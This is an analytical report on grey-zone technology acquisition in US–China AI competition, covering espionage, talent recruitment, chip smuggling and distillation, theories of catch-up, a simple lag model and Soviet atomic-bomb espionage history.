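# Grey-zone methods in great-power technology competition and their use in frontier AI development

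## What grey-zone methods are and what a trailing AI developer would need to obtain

Grey-zone methods are hostile or covert ways for a state to gain on a rival while staying below the threshold of armed conflict. In technology competition, they are mostly used to obtain what the rival knows or makes. A government or firm may steal designs, pay the rival's experts to move or share their work, or buy restricted goods through a front company. These methods are old, and many countries have used them. Today the most contested field is advanced artificial intelligence, where US companies lead, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and the US government restricts the sale of powerful AI chips to China. Most of the public evidence comes from US prosecutors, officials, companies and research institutes and concerns Chinese acquisition of US technology. Western use of the same methods is harder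 to see in this evidence.

### The grey zone in strategic writing

The term "grey zone" comes from military strategy and at first had little to do with technology. *Blurred Lines* (Stoker and Whiteside, 2020) traced it to a 1995 article on international law. It spread after 2015, when General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, spoke to Congress about conflicts that fitted neither peace nor war. Analysts applied it to Russia's deniable soldiers in Ukraine and to China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. In both cases a state took territory in steps too small or too ambiguous to start a war over.

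*Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015), by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, describes a planned campaign that falls between ordinary diplomacy and open military aggression. The campaign pursues ambitious political goals gradually, using mostly non-military tools and staying below the thresholds that would provoke escalation. In Mazarr's account, the states that choose it want to revise the international order but depend on its trade and fear a major war. Hal Brands's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives a similar definition but puts more weight on how aggressors try to make it hard to prove who was responsible. *Competition in the Gray Zone* (2022), by Lin, Garafola and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, counts nearly 80 tactics that China had used against Taiwan, Japan, Vietnam, India and the Philippines.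 It includes only coercive government activity that went beyond regular diplomacy and trade but stopped short of military force. It also warns that definitions vary so much that studies are hard to compare.

Critics noticed this problem early. In *50 Shades of Gray*, Elkus (2015) pointed out that people were using the term both for Russia's low-key operations in Ukraine and for the Islamic State, which fought open battles and advertised its beheadings. An analyst learns little about either from a category that includes both. Elkus also thought the idea was old. If an opponent retaliates only above some threshold, it is "just common sense" to keep your misdeeds below it, and strategists already had terms for doing so, such as salami-slicing, which means taking a contested thing in steps that are each too small to fight over.

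Mazarr partly conceded both points, but replied that the new campaigns were unusually coherent, intentional and urgent. Elkus still disagreed. In *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (War on the Rocks, 2015), he noted that the United States, Britain and France had all used such methods while defending the existing order, so using them hardly marks a state as revisionist. He also challenged Mazarr's account of motive, arguing that nuclear weapons may make states feel safe enough to act in the grey zone rather than push them into it.

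Brands had a better answer: he accepted the criticism and narrowed the concept. A useful concept has to exclude something, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay excludes the Islamic State and Boko Haram because they wage open war. Stoker and Whiteside would rather drop the term. They argue that a state is at peace unless it is in armed conflict, that competition in peacetime is normal, and that governments that use a term for something in between are tempted to treat rivalry as war. Their warning applies with some force to technology, since copying a chip design is plainly not a military act. The term is still useful if it refers only to a set of methods and implies no theory about who uses them or why.

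Most definitions of grey-zone methods fit technology theft loosely because they center on coercion, and a thief who copies a file coerces nobody. Technology theft is not among the 20 tactics that Lin and colleagues ranked as most problematic. RAND's *The Chinese Communist Party's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* lists espionage and grey-zone operations as separate elements of political warfare. A definition from a US military study fits covert acquisition better because it is based on ambiguity and unclear attribution. Popp and Canna (2016) discussed this definition with a panel of experts in *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone*.

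The Government of Canada's *China, Science and Technology, and Hybrid Competition*, a paper from about 2019, makes the most direct case for including technology. It finds the same traits in China's technology strategy as in its territorial tactics: actions kept within bounds, uncertainty about whether the aim is military or commercial, a blurred line between public and private actors, and a counter-narrative for foreign audiences. It also explains that theft had drawn no serious punishment because each loss is small, victims fear angering Beijing, Washington has other business with China, and nobody can measure the damage well. The paper repeats a 2015 estimate by William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, that cyber-enabled economic espionage cost the US economy $400 billion a year, with 90 per cent of the theft originating in China. Because the damage is so hard to measure,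 the estimate is better evidence of official concern than of the actual loss.

How much a target should worry depends on the act. RAND's *Response Options for Coercive Aggression Below the Threshold of Major War* separates aggressive actions, which the United States should deter, from moderate ones, which it should discourage over time, and persistent ones, which it must live with and compete against. Most technology acquisition looks persistent by that standard, but theft of a leading AI model might not.

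According to the Government of Canada paper, Beijing says that claims of theft are slander, insult the work of Chinese scientists and distract from the United States' own record of cyber espionage. Xi Jinping has warned against "knowledge blockades" that slow innovation everywhere, and Chinese leaders see US technology restrictions as containment. Lin and colleagues found that China regards grey-zone activity as a natural extension of how countries use their power, which is similar to what Elkus says about all countries.

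### Legal, illegal and extralegal transfer

For technology, classifying methods by their legality is more useful than placing them in a zone between war and peace. In testimony before the Senate Small Business Committee (2025), William Hannas, a China specialist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divided Chinese technology transfer into legal, illegal and extralegal. Hannas and Tatlow's *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021) treats the three as parts of one "hybrid" system that works alongside China's own research.

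Technology transfer is ordinarily legal. CNA (2020), a US research organisation, identified four legal routes: trade, conditions on market access, overseas investment and the movement of people. Under market access conditions, for example, a foreign manufacturer hands over technology in return for permission to sell in China. This bargain is legal, though it often disappoints the manufacturer, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*.

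Illegal transfer includes hacking, patent infringement and theft by insiders. Hannas lists self-driving technology among the fields where espionage cases have come to light.

Hannas calls a technology transfer "extralegal" when it happens without supervision and nobody has established whether it is legal. More precisely, no law clearly forbids these routes, but the technology's owner or its government tries to prevent them. His standard example is the Thousand Talents programme, through which the Chinese state recruits leading scientists working abroad. A CSET summary of his views adds technology transfer centres and "returned scholar parks", which are business parks for researchers coming home. A scientist who accepts a post in China and describes there what she learned in California may have broken a contract or a disclosure rule, or she may have broken no rule.

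Specialists tend to think this category matters most. A Hoover Institution report calls extralegal transfer a far more serious threat than cyber intrusion and clandestine spying. In their 2019 report *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI-related transfer were not illegal, and wrote that many transfers, possibly most, go unmonitored and are unknown outside China. This weakens the argument, because if the flow is mostly invisible, nobody can compare its size with that of espionage. The ranking therefore rests on expert judgement about how large and well organised the programmes are. Hannas and Chang also think China's reputation as a copycat is overstated, and Hannas has warned against overreacting by shutting out Chinese students.

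A purchase can also move from one category to another when the rules change. In early 2022 a Chinese company could lawfully buy Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip. By that autumn the same sale required a US licence, and making it without one could be a crime.

### Three methods and the motives behind them

Industrial espionage means covertly taking commercial or technical secrets for a firm or a state. An outsider breaks into a network, finds the valuable files and copies them out. An insider uses access the employer has already granted to copy files, and may take them to a new job. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes another form, in which the taking is disguised as research collaboration. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that most major past intrusions resulted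 from lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data. He considers AI companies attractive targets because many are young, have little experience of skilled spies and make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their systems.

In directed recruitment, a state identifies the skills it lacks and pays for them, often through a talent programme, which rewards researchers abroad for moving or for sharing their work part-time. The state can gain those skills without anyone handing over documents. Researchers also routinely change employers without such direction, and ITIF calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial.

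Covert procurement means buying restricted goods while hiding the true buyer or destination. The Jamestown Foundation distinguishes smuggling, which evades customs, from diversion, in which the buyer names a false end user. In a simple diversion, a company in a third country orders the goods, declares that it will use them itself, and then ships them to the real user. The seller may know about the diversion, suspect it, or be unaware of it.

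The evidence suggests that both state direction and private motives drive this activity. Chinese hackers have stolen for their own profit as well as for national goals, according to the Government of Canada paper. It suggests that some Thousand Talents recruits may have had instructions from intelligence agencies, while others drew two salaries or set up shadow laboratories out of greed or ignorance of the rules. Chinese venture capital in Silicon Valley makes commercial sense and also provides insight into technology with military uses.

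Firms and the state can have different aims. Lohn reports that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Washington loosened its controls in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Beijing apparently wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that meant shortages. This suggests that at least some of the smuggling served companies that wanted computing power more than their government wanted them to have it. So evidence that stolen or smuggled goods went to China does not prove that the Chinese state ordered the theft or smuggling.

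### What the law forbids

No treaty bans spying in general. States punish foreign spies under domestic criminal law while running their own, and spying violates international law only when an operation breaks some other rule, such as the protection of embassies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a political promise that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Lohn remembers the optimism around the agreement but hears much less about it now.

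National law is stricter. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and ordinary commercial theft up to 10. To secure the heavier charge, prosecutors must prove whom the theft was meant to benefit, which is harder when motives are mixed. Wilfully evading US export controls, which forbid selling listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a licence, carries up to 20 years. China made stealing trade secrets for foreign organisations a specific crime in 2021. These laws mostly don't cover recruitment, unless the recruit takes protected material or lies about foreign funding.

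Distillation, a practice peculiar to AI, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the status of distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Lohn reviewed the US statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage and found it uncertain whether any of them prohibits this. Senators introduced a bill against it in April 2026, which Lohn thought might be ineffective. For now, unauthorised distillation is about as clear a case of extralegal transfer as any in the field.

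### What a trailing AI developer may lack

An AI developer that has fallen behind may lack several things. It needs compute, the processing power for training and running models, which in practice means large numbers of advanced chips. It may want a rival's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the finished model without paying to train it. It may also want algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train models better or more cheaply. It can use the outputs of a stronger model as training material, a method called distillation. It may also need experienced people, who have some of this algorithmic knowledge as well as know-how that no document conveys.

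| What is lacking | Industrial espionage | Directed recruitment | Covert procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can supply designs, which still need a factory | Can supply engineers for a domestic substitute | Main route: smuggling or a false end user |
| Model weights | Main route: intrusion or an insider | Only if the recruit brings files, which is theft | Little use while the owner does not sell copies |
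| Algorithmic secrets | Can supply code, notes and internal papers | Main route: recruits know what worked and what failed | Little use |
| Outputs of stronger models | Possible, through hijacked accounts or stolen logs | Little use | Main route: accounts that hide the real user |
| Experienced people | Can identify whom to approach | Main route | None |

Distillation falls under covert procurement because a developer in China has to disguise itself to buy answers from the leading US companies' models. Those companies, as Lohn notes, do not offer their services there. The disguise resembles a front company's, but the developer is buying text, which does not pass through customs.

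The inputs are poor substitutes for one another. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and they do not reveal how the developer they were stolen from will build its next model. A developer that has chips but lacks skilled people will produce expensive failures. Skilled people can make a small budget go further, but they cannot fully make up for a lack of chips.

What a trailing developer needs also depends on its goal. Lohn argues that US and Chinese companies have different goals. US companies want the most capable system at almost any cost, hoping for one that can replace large parts of the workforce and improve itself. Chinese companies want wide adoption, and give away models that are good enough for many uses and cheap to develop. If he is right, a Chinese developer might gain more from a cheaper way to match recent models than from a stolen copy of the newest one.

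### Two meanings of lag

People usually state the gap between AI developers in months, but the number can mean two things. Lag usually means the backward-looking gap, which is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how many months the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis, points out that the backward-looking gap is a measurement, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and growth.

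If L(t) is the leader's score on some capability scale at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the backward gap b satisfies L(t − b) = F(t) and the forward gap f satisfies F(t + f) = L(t). If both improve along straight lines, b is the difference in scores divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and f is the same difference divided by the follower's. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 15 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The backward gap is 6/15 of a year, or 4.8 months, and the forward gap is 6/10 of a year, or 7.2 months. A follower that improves more slowly than the leader will always look closer on the backward measure. For the Chinese model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward gap at roughly five months and the forward gap at nearly nine.

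Real measurements are rougher than this. Developers release models in jumps, so the follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Measuring the gap from the release of the weaker model overstates it, and measuring from the stronger understates it. An analyst can instead fit a trend line through each side's releases and compare the lines, which smooths out the jumps but also hides a sudden break. The gap also depends on the test, since a follower may catch up in programming but stay behind in mathematics. Finally, a model can be in use inside a company before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, so a lag counted from public releases can miss part of the leader's head start.

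The value of a theft also depends on the two rates of improvement. Suppose the follower in the example steals the leader's weights and draws level overnight. If it still gains 10 points a year against the leader's 15, after a year it will be 5 points behind, a backward gap of four months. Without the theft it would have been 11 points behind, a gap of nearly nine months. The theft leaves the follower less far behind, but the gap keeps growing at the same pace unless the follower can also learn from the stolen model. That depends on tacit knowledge (know-how that comes only with practice) and on absorptive capacity (the ability to understand and use knowledge from outside).

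## Theory: when copying closes a technology gap

The best-known account of how latecomers catch up comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued in 1951 that a late start brings advantages as well as problems. Later research found three limits on those advantages: a follower may not understand what it obtains, the people who know most may never have written down what they know, and the technology may be too complex to reproduce.

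### The advantage of backwardness

Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) disputes Marx's claim that an advanced country shows a backward one its future. Germany broadly followed England's road, but backward countries often industrialised at a different speed and by different means. They could borrow machines and methods that others had spent decades developing, and the more backward they were, the more they depended on this borrowing. They also found substitutes for what they lacked. Fishlow's (2003) review of the book gives the standard examples. Germany was short of capital and built large banks to supply it, while Russia was further behind and relied on the state.

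The same reasoning applies to a military or commercial rival. A follower saves research money, avoids the leader's dead ends, and can spend what it saves on improvements. An article in China-US Focus used Gerschenkron's work to argue that the United States may not be able to keep its military lead through technology, because China can imitate more cheaply than the United States can invent.

Fishlow notes that the theory draws mostly on successes. This weakness matters for any claim about copying because countries that borrowed technology and stayed poor rarely appear among the examples.

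Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Let q be the follower's technology as a share of the frontier's. Each unit of effort that firms spend on adopting technology produces an advance of θq^(−ε), where θ is absorptive capacity and ε is a positive number that sets how quickly adoption gets harder as the follower closes in. A country far behind has a lot left to copy and advances quickly, then slows as q rises. In the long run it settles at

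q* = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g))]^(1/ε)

Here g is the frontier's growth rate, Γ the cost of adoption, π the profit from a new product, β the share of that profit a firm can expect to keep, and ρ the rate at which people discount the future. At q*, the follower grows at the same rate as the frontier. Higher absorptive capacity or cheaper adoption narrows the gap, but neither changes the long-run growth rate.

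Applied to espionage, the model implies that a single theft has only a temporary effect. The theft lifts q above q*, but the follower then has less left to copy, so q drifts back. A permanent espionage programme works like a lower Γ and narrows the gap for as long as it continues. With ε equal to 1, halving the cost of adoption would raise a follower from 40 to 80 per cent of the frontier. A faster-moving frontier widens the gap, because a higher g lowers q*.

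The model takes the frontier's growth as given, so it can't be used to determine whether a follower might overtake the leader. Acemoglu and colleagues mention other research on leapfrogging, in which a lagging country moves ahead by adopting a new technology faster. They also describe a trap in which large firms that grew by imitating may block the shift to innovation that a country needs once it nears the frontier.

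### Absorptive capacity

A firm's capacity to absorb outside knowledge, which economists write as θ, depends mostly on what its people already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, divide it into the abilities to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They start from research on individual learning, including an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

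A firm's own research therefore produces new findings and keeps the firm able to understand other people's. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more this second function matters. If anyone could use the knowledge without special expertise, the firm's own research would make no difference to how much it absorbed. Theft is usually a poor substitute for research, because a firm that cuts its laboratories and relies on spies may soon be unable to use what they steal.

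This effect works against the one Gerschenkron described, because the follower with the most to copy is often the least able to copy it. East German espionage paid off most in industries that were already close to West German levels. Together, the two effects suggest that copying helps most when the gap is moderate, so that the follower still has something to learn and can already understand it.

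Cohen and Levinthal call the worst outcome "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments there, so it sees no reason to invest again while catching up gets more expensive. Their example is Monsanto, which stopped making a type of high-purity silicon. The economist Robert Reich feared that the company could not return, because each generation of the technology built on the one before.

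A firm can probably hire only part of the knowledge it lacks, because much of what makes an expert useful is familiarity with a particular employer's products, routines and people. Research shows that new technical staff take considerable time to settle in, and a state that recruits scientists from a rival should expect the same delay.

### Tacit knowledge

Even a well-prepared follower can fail if the instructions are incomplete. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser whose design had already been published. None got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built the laser themselves, and advice from intermediaries who had not built one did not help.

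MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) made the same argument about a much larger project. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* gives their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in a document or computer file.

By April 1943 the theory of the atomic bomb was explicit enough for the physicist Robert Serber to explain it to new staff at the Los Alamos laboratory in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner said the rest would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, which MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reproduces, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

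Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of the trouble was with practical problems that had looked simple. The scientists had planned to fire two pieces of plutonium together with a gun. Plutonium from the new reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for this, so they had to crush a sphere of it with explosives, which nobody had ever needed to mould so precisely. The calculations were too formal to help much until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid motion, arrived with an intuition for the physics involved.

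Designing nuclear weapons still required judgement after forty years of practice and computing. Designers in the 1980s used programs of up to a million lines, yet considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 per cent of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

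However, Los Alamos is an imperfect guide to copying because its staff were inventing. An imitator who knew which design had worked could have skipped many of their problems. Besides know-how, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage large construction projects, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When a weapons programme stalls, it is hard to tell which requirement held it up.

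### Complexity and the two cases of Gilli and Gilli

Gilli and Gilli (2019) most directly challenge the idea of an advantage of backwardness in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate since the late 19th century because they have become so much more complex. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had 300,000. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million.

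Any two components can interfere with each other, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of components. A system with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

Complexity raises the absorptive capacity an imitator needs. Through the spy John Walker's network, the Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Complexity also spreads tacit knowledge across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could supply only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original owner can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a warhead material codenamed Fogbank, it found few records and almost none of the original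 experts, and spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make it.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete, including its own. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, resisted more capable and costlier ships because they might break up the political coalition that paid for the fleet, and his navy ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, using the steelmaker Krupp's skill in armour and the country's strong chemical industry. By 1910 or 1911, German firms were also making modern turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had similar hit rates, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent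 of German shells hitting their targets.

China failed to match the US F-22 stealth fighter by copying it, although its chances seemed far better than Germany's had been. Its economy grew by about 3,000 per cent between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88 per cent for Germany's between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained a US stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, built Russian fighters under licence, and spent about $22 billion on engine development from 2010 to 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, with weaker engines and features that made it easier to detect. China's intended engine for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had reportedly not found the main cause. An executive at a Chinese engine company said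 that China had faced the same setbacks as every other engine-making power.

The savings were modest too. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but these estimates imply 16 to 30 per cent. The comparison also does not separate the effect of copying from the effects of lower Chinese wages and the J-20's lower performance.

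The evidence is stronger for engines than for electronics. Little was known about the J-20's radar and data systems, so Gilli and Gilli inferred weakness there from reported problems with its flight-control software. Their account also stops in early 2019, and China may have caught up since. They claim only that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it was bound to fail.

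The German case has a different problem. Germany had limited access to British technology and made little use of what it could get, so it caught up mainly through its own industry. Germany's success supports the claim that building a first-class weapon was once easier, but it is weak evidence of how well copying used to work.

### Objections and replies

*International Security*, which had published the article, also published a response by Horowitz and Pasandideh and a reply by Gilli and Gilli as *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it came to overlap with commercial technology. The original article disputes this view. Gilli and Gilli think the overlap helps imitators much less than it once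 did. During the First World War, car makers could use their existing factories to make aircraft and tanks, but stealth coatings and supersonic engines need equipment and experience that commercial firms do not have.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, questioned the choice of cases. He argued that Germany had the easier task because the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that the *Dreadnought*'s turbines, steel and fire-control equipment were themselves new or still in development. They added that the F-22 also built on earlier work, improving on the F-117's stealth and on engine technology from the 1970s.

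The reply makes the two innovations look more alike, but it also suggests that China started further behind than Germany did. If the F-22 refined technologies that America had worked on for 30 years, China had to catch up on all of them at once, starting from Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Germany, by contrast, was already building battleships and had excellent steel. China's longer delay may therefore reflect its starting point as well as the greater complexity of the technology, and two cases are too few to separate these effects.

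In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, the authors said that their most common critics were political scientists who believed that a determined state would find a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli answered that some production skills take many years to learn, however much a government wants them. Gady objected, more practically, that China may not need to match American ships and aircraft if cheaper missiles can destroy them. Gilli agreed that such counter-weapons are often much cheaper, but pointed out that China was buying aircraft carriers and fighters as well. How much a technology gap matters depends on what the follower wants, and this is also true in AI.

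### A model of repeated theft

None of these theories specifies how many months a follower gains from a theft, but a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a follower is 8 months behind and obtains a snapshot, meaning a copy of the leader's technology as it stood on one date. The snapshot is 1 month old when it arrives, and the follower needs 3 months to put it to use. By then the snapshot is 4 months old, so the follower's lag has fallen to 4 months. If the follower then advances at 0.8 of the leader's pace, its lag grows by 0.2 months every month and returns to 8 months after 20 months.

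More generally, let a be the snapshot's age, d the delay before use, r the follower's pace as a share of the leader's, and T the number of months between one usable copy and the next. The lag ranges from a + d to a + d + (1 − r)T. If the follower repeats the theft every 6 months, the lag stays between 4 and 5.2 months. More frequent thefts reduce the maximum lag but not the minimum. The follower therefore can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because a copy is always older than what the leader has now.

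A follower must move faster than the leader to overtake it. If it does, copying can shorten the time needed to catch up by reducing the lag. At 1.1 times the leader's pace, a follower would need 80 months to close an 8-month lag, but only 40 months to close a 4-month one.

If the leader's pace doubles while the follower's own pace stays the same, the follower moves at 0.4 of the leader's pace and loses 0.6 months of ground every month. A theft still cuts the lag to 4 months, but the benefit is gone in under 7 months. Thefts every 6 months keep the lag between 4 and 7.6 months. Each month of lag also represents twice as much progress as before.

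| Situation | Lag just after a theft (months) | Lag 6 months later | Months until lag is 8 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower moves at 0.8 of the leader's pace | 4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Leader's pace doubles, follower's does not | 4 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Both paces double | 4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| First case, but the copy is usable after half a month | 1.5 | 2.7 | 32.5 |

The figures for a faster leader apply only once the follower is working through technology that the leader built at the new pace. Until then, the backward-looking lag reflects little of the change. If the follower is 4 months behind on the day the leader speeds up, it needs 5 months to reach the level the leader had that day. Over those 5 months, its lag grows only from 4 months to 5, but the gap measured in months of progress at the leader's old pace grows from 4 to 10.

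The model treats technology as a single quantity and holds the follower's own pace constant after a theft. In practice, a follower might learn from the copy and speed up, or neglect its own research and slow down. The leader might also improve its security after the first theft. A copy is useful only if a + d is less than the existing lag, and the inputs to AI differ most in whether they meet this condition.

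### How the theory fits AI

Model weights are the easiest input to use. They are entirely explicit knowledge, stored as a file of numbers, and a thief with enough suitable chips and some engineers who know how to run large models could perhaps have them working within weeks. This comes close to Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, in which absorbing the knowledge takes no special expertise. Horowitz's word "lootable" fits weights better than it fits fighter aircraft. A model has the kind of complexity that defeats imitators of the F-22, but training has already dealt with it, so the thief doesn't need to understand how the parts fit together.

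Stolen weights shorten a developer's lag only once, since they do not show how to build the next model. Training on a stronger model's outputs has a similar limit, though results vary across experiments on how much it helps.

A model that can do AI research would be an exception, because a thief who copied it would obtain some of the skill that normally stays in people's heads. AI has already passed the limit that Gilli and Gilli described in 2019, when they wrote that machine learning could only complement human creativity in design work. The thief could use the model to advance faster, but how much faster would depend on chips, because the model would need computing power both to run and to test its ideas.

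Training methods require more tacit knowledge. Code and internal papers can describe a method, but choosing the data and deciding whether to abandon a training run that is going badly also take experience. A developer that already trains large models has much of that experience and could probably use a stolen method within months, while one that has never trained a large model might get almost nothing from the same files. Recruits can supply some of the missing experience, after the delay Cohen and Levinthal describe. Unlike weights, a better method can speed up the follower's progress, at least until the leader replaces the method.

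Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest for chip manufacture, which needs the most tacit knowledge. As with the Soviet propellers, stolen instructions are of little use without machines precise enough to carry them out and workers who have learned to run those machines. If a stolen production process takes five years to master, it helps only a follower that is more than five years behind. A company that smuggles in finished chips, however, only needs to know how to use them.

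## Historical archives: the atomic bomb, Soviet computers and Cold War procurement

The Soviet Union spent decades stealing, buying and imitating Western technology. Historians can now read many of the files and see what happened to stolen designs after they reached Moscow, which outsiders rarely learn while a technology race is under way.

### What the atomic spies supplied

In the late summer of 1941 Britain decided to build an atomic bomb, relying on the secret MAUD report. The report estimated that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. A copy had reached Moscow by October. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says the spy who passed it to the Soviets was John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" who worked for Soviet intelligence.

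Soviet leaders did nothing with the report at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. According to a KGB officer quoted in *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Corporation article on Holloway's book, Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. Stalin approved a small project only in September 1942. Its scientific director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, read the report soon afterwards and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, counts only 25 scientists in Kurchatov's laboratory in April 1944, two and a half years after good intelligence had reached Moscow.

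The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain and went to Los Alamos in 1944. He told Moscow about the stray neutrons that had ruined the Americans' plan for a plutonium gun. Soviet physicists could not have discovered this problem themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also explained implosion, the explosive method that replaced the gun. He sent a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945 and also supplied a sketch with its main dimensions.

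Accounts differ on how complete the Soviet designers' information was. Shamberg writes that they had data on the nuclear charge but not on how to detonate it, while Holloway credits Fuchs with providing key information on implosion. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books says that Kurchatov's team designed its own explosive lenses, the shaped charges that make the blast converge on the core.

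### Checking the plans and copying the bomb

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. He presented it as promising lines of research, and they did the work independently. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition, and that many scientists assumed another secret group was working on the same problems.

In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Higgins reports how Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, described using some of the stolen papers. The sketches came without all the calculations, so his team had to repeat the Americans' work to check for planted false information. This took time, but it also meant the team understood what it was building.

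The Soviet physicists had a design of their own and were reluctant to drop it. After Hiroshima, the project adopted the American design because relations with Washington were getting worse and the American bomb was known to work. Peter Kapitsa, one of the country's most eminent physicists, objected in a letter to Stalin in November 1945, writing that the American way was very long and expensive and that the Soviet Union should find its own. He soon left the project's governing committee. The bomb the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 followed the American design.

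Two years later the Soviet Union tested its own design, which weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Copying had been a safer and faster way to get a bomb, but according to Shamberg, Khariton later wrote that it had slowed the development of the Soviet design.

### Uranium, reactors and forced labour

Fuchs could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough for the project. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for an experimental reactor alone. In April 1945 the Soviet mines in Central Asia had only 565 workers, and donkeys and camels carried ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

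The Soviet project met its immediate need for uranium in Germany, where a search party that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the reactor. The Americans were meanwhile trying to deny uranium to their ally. Their troops removed about 1,000 tons from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the US bomb project, had set up a trust to buy up foreign supplies. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium and that this monopoly significantly hampered the Soviet project.

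The experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. A larger reactor began making plutonium in June 1948, but the engineers had to shut it down for a time because of problems. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, so the test that shocked the US government was behind the Soviet schedule. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Prisoners did much of the construction.

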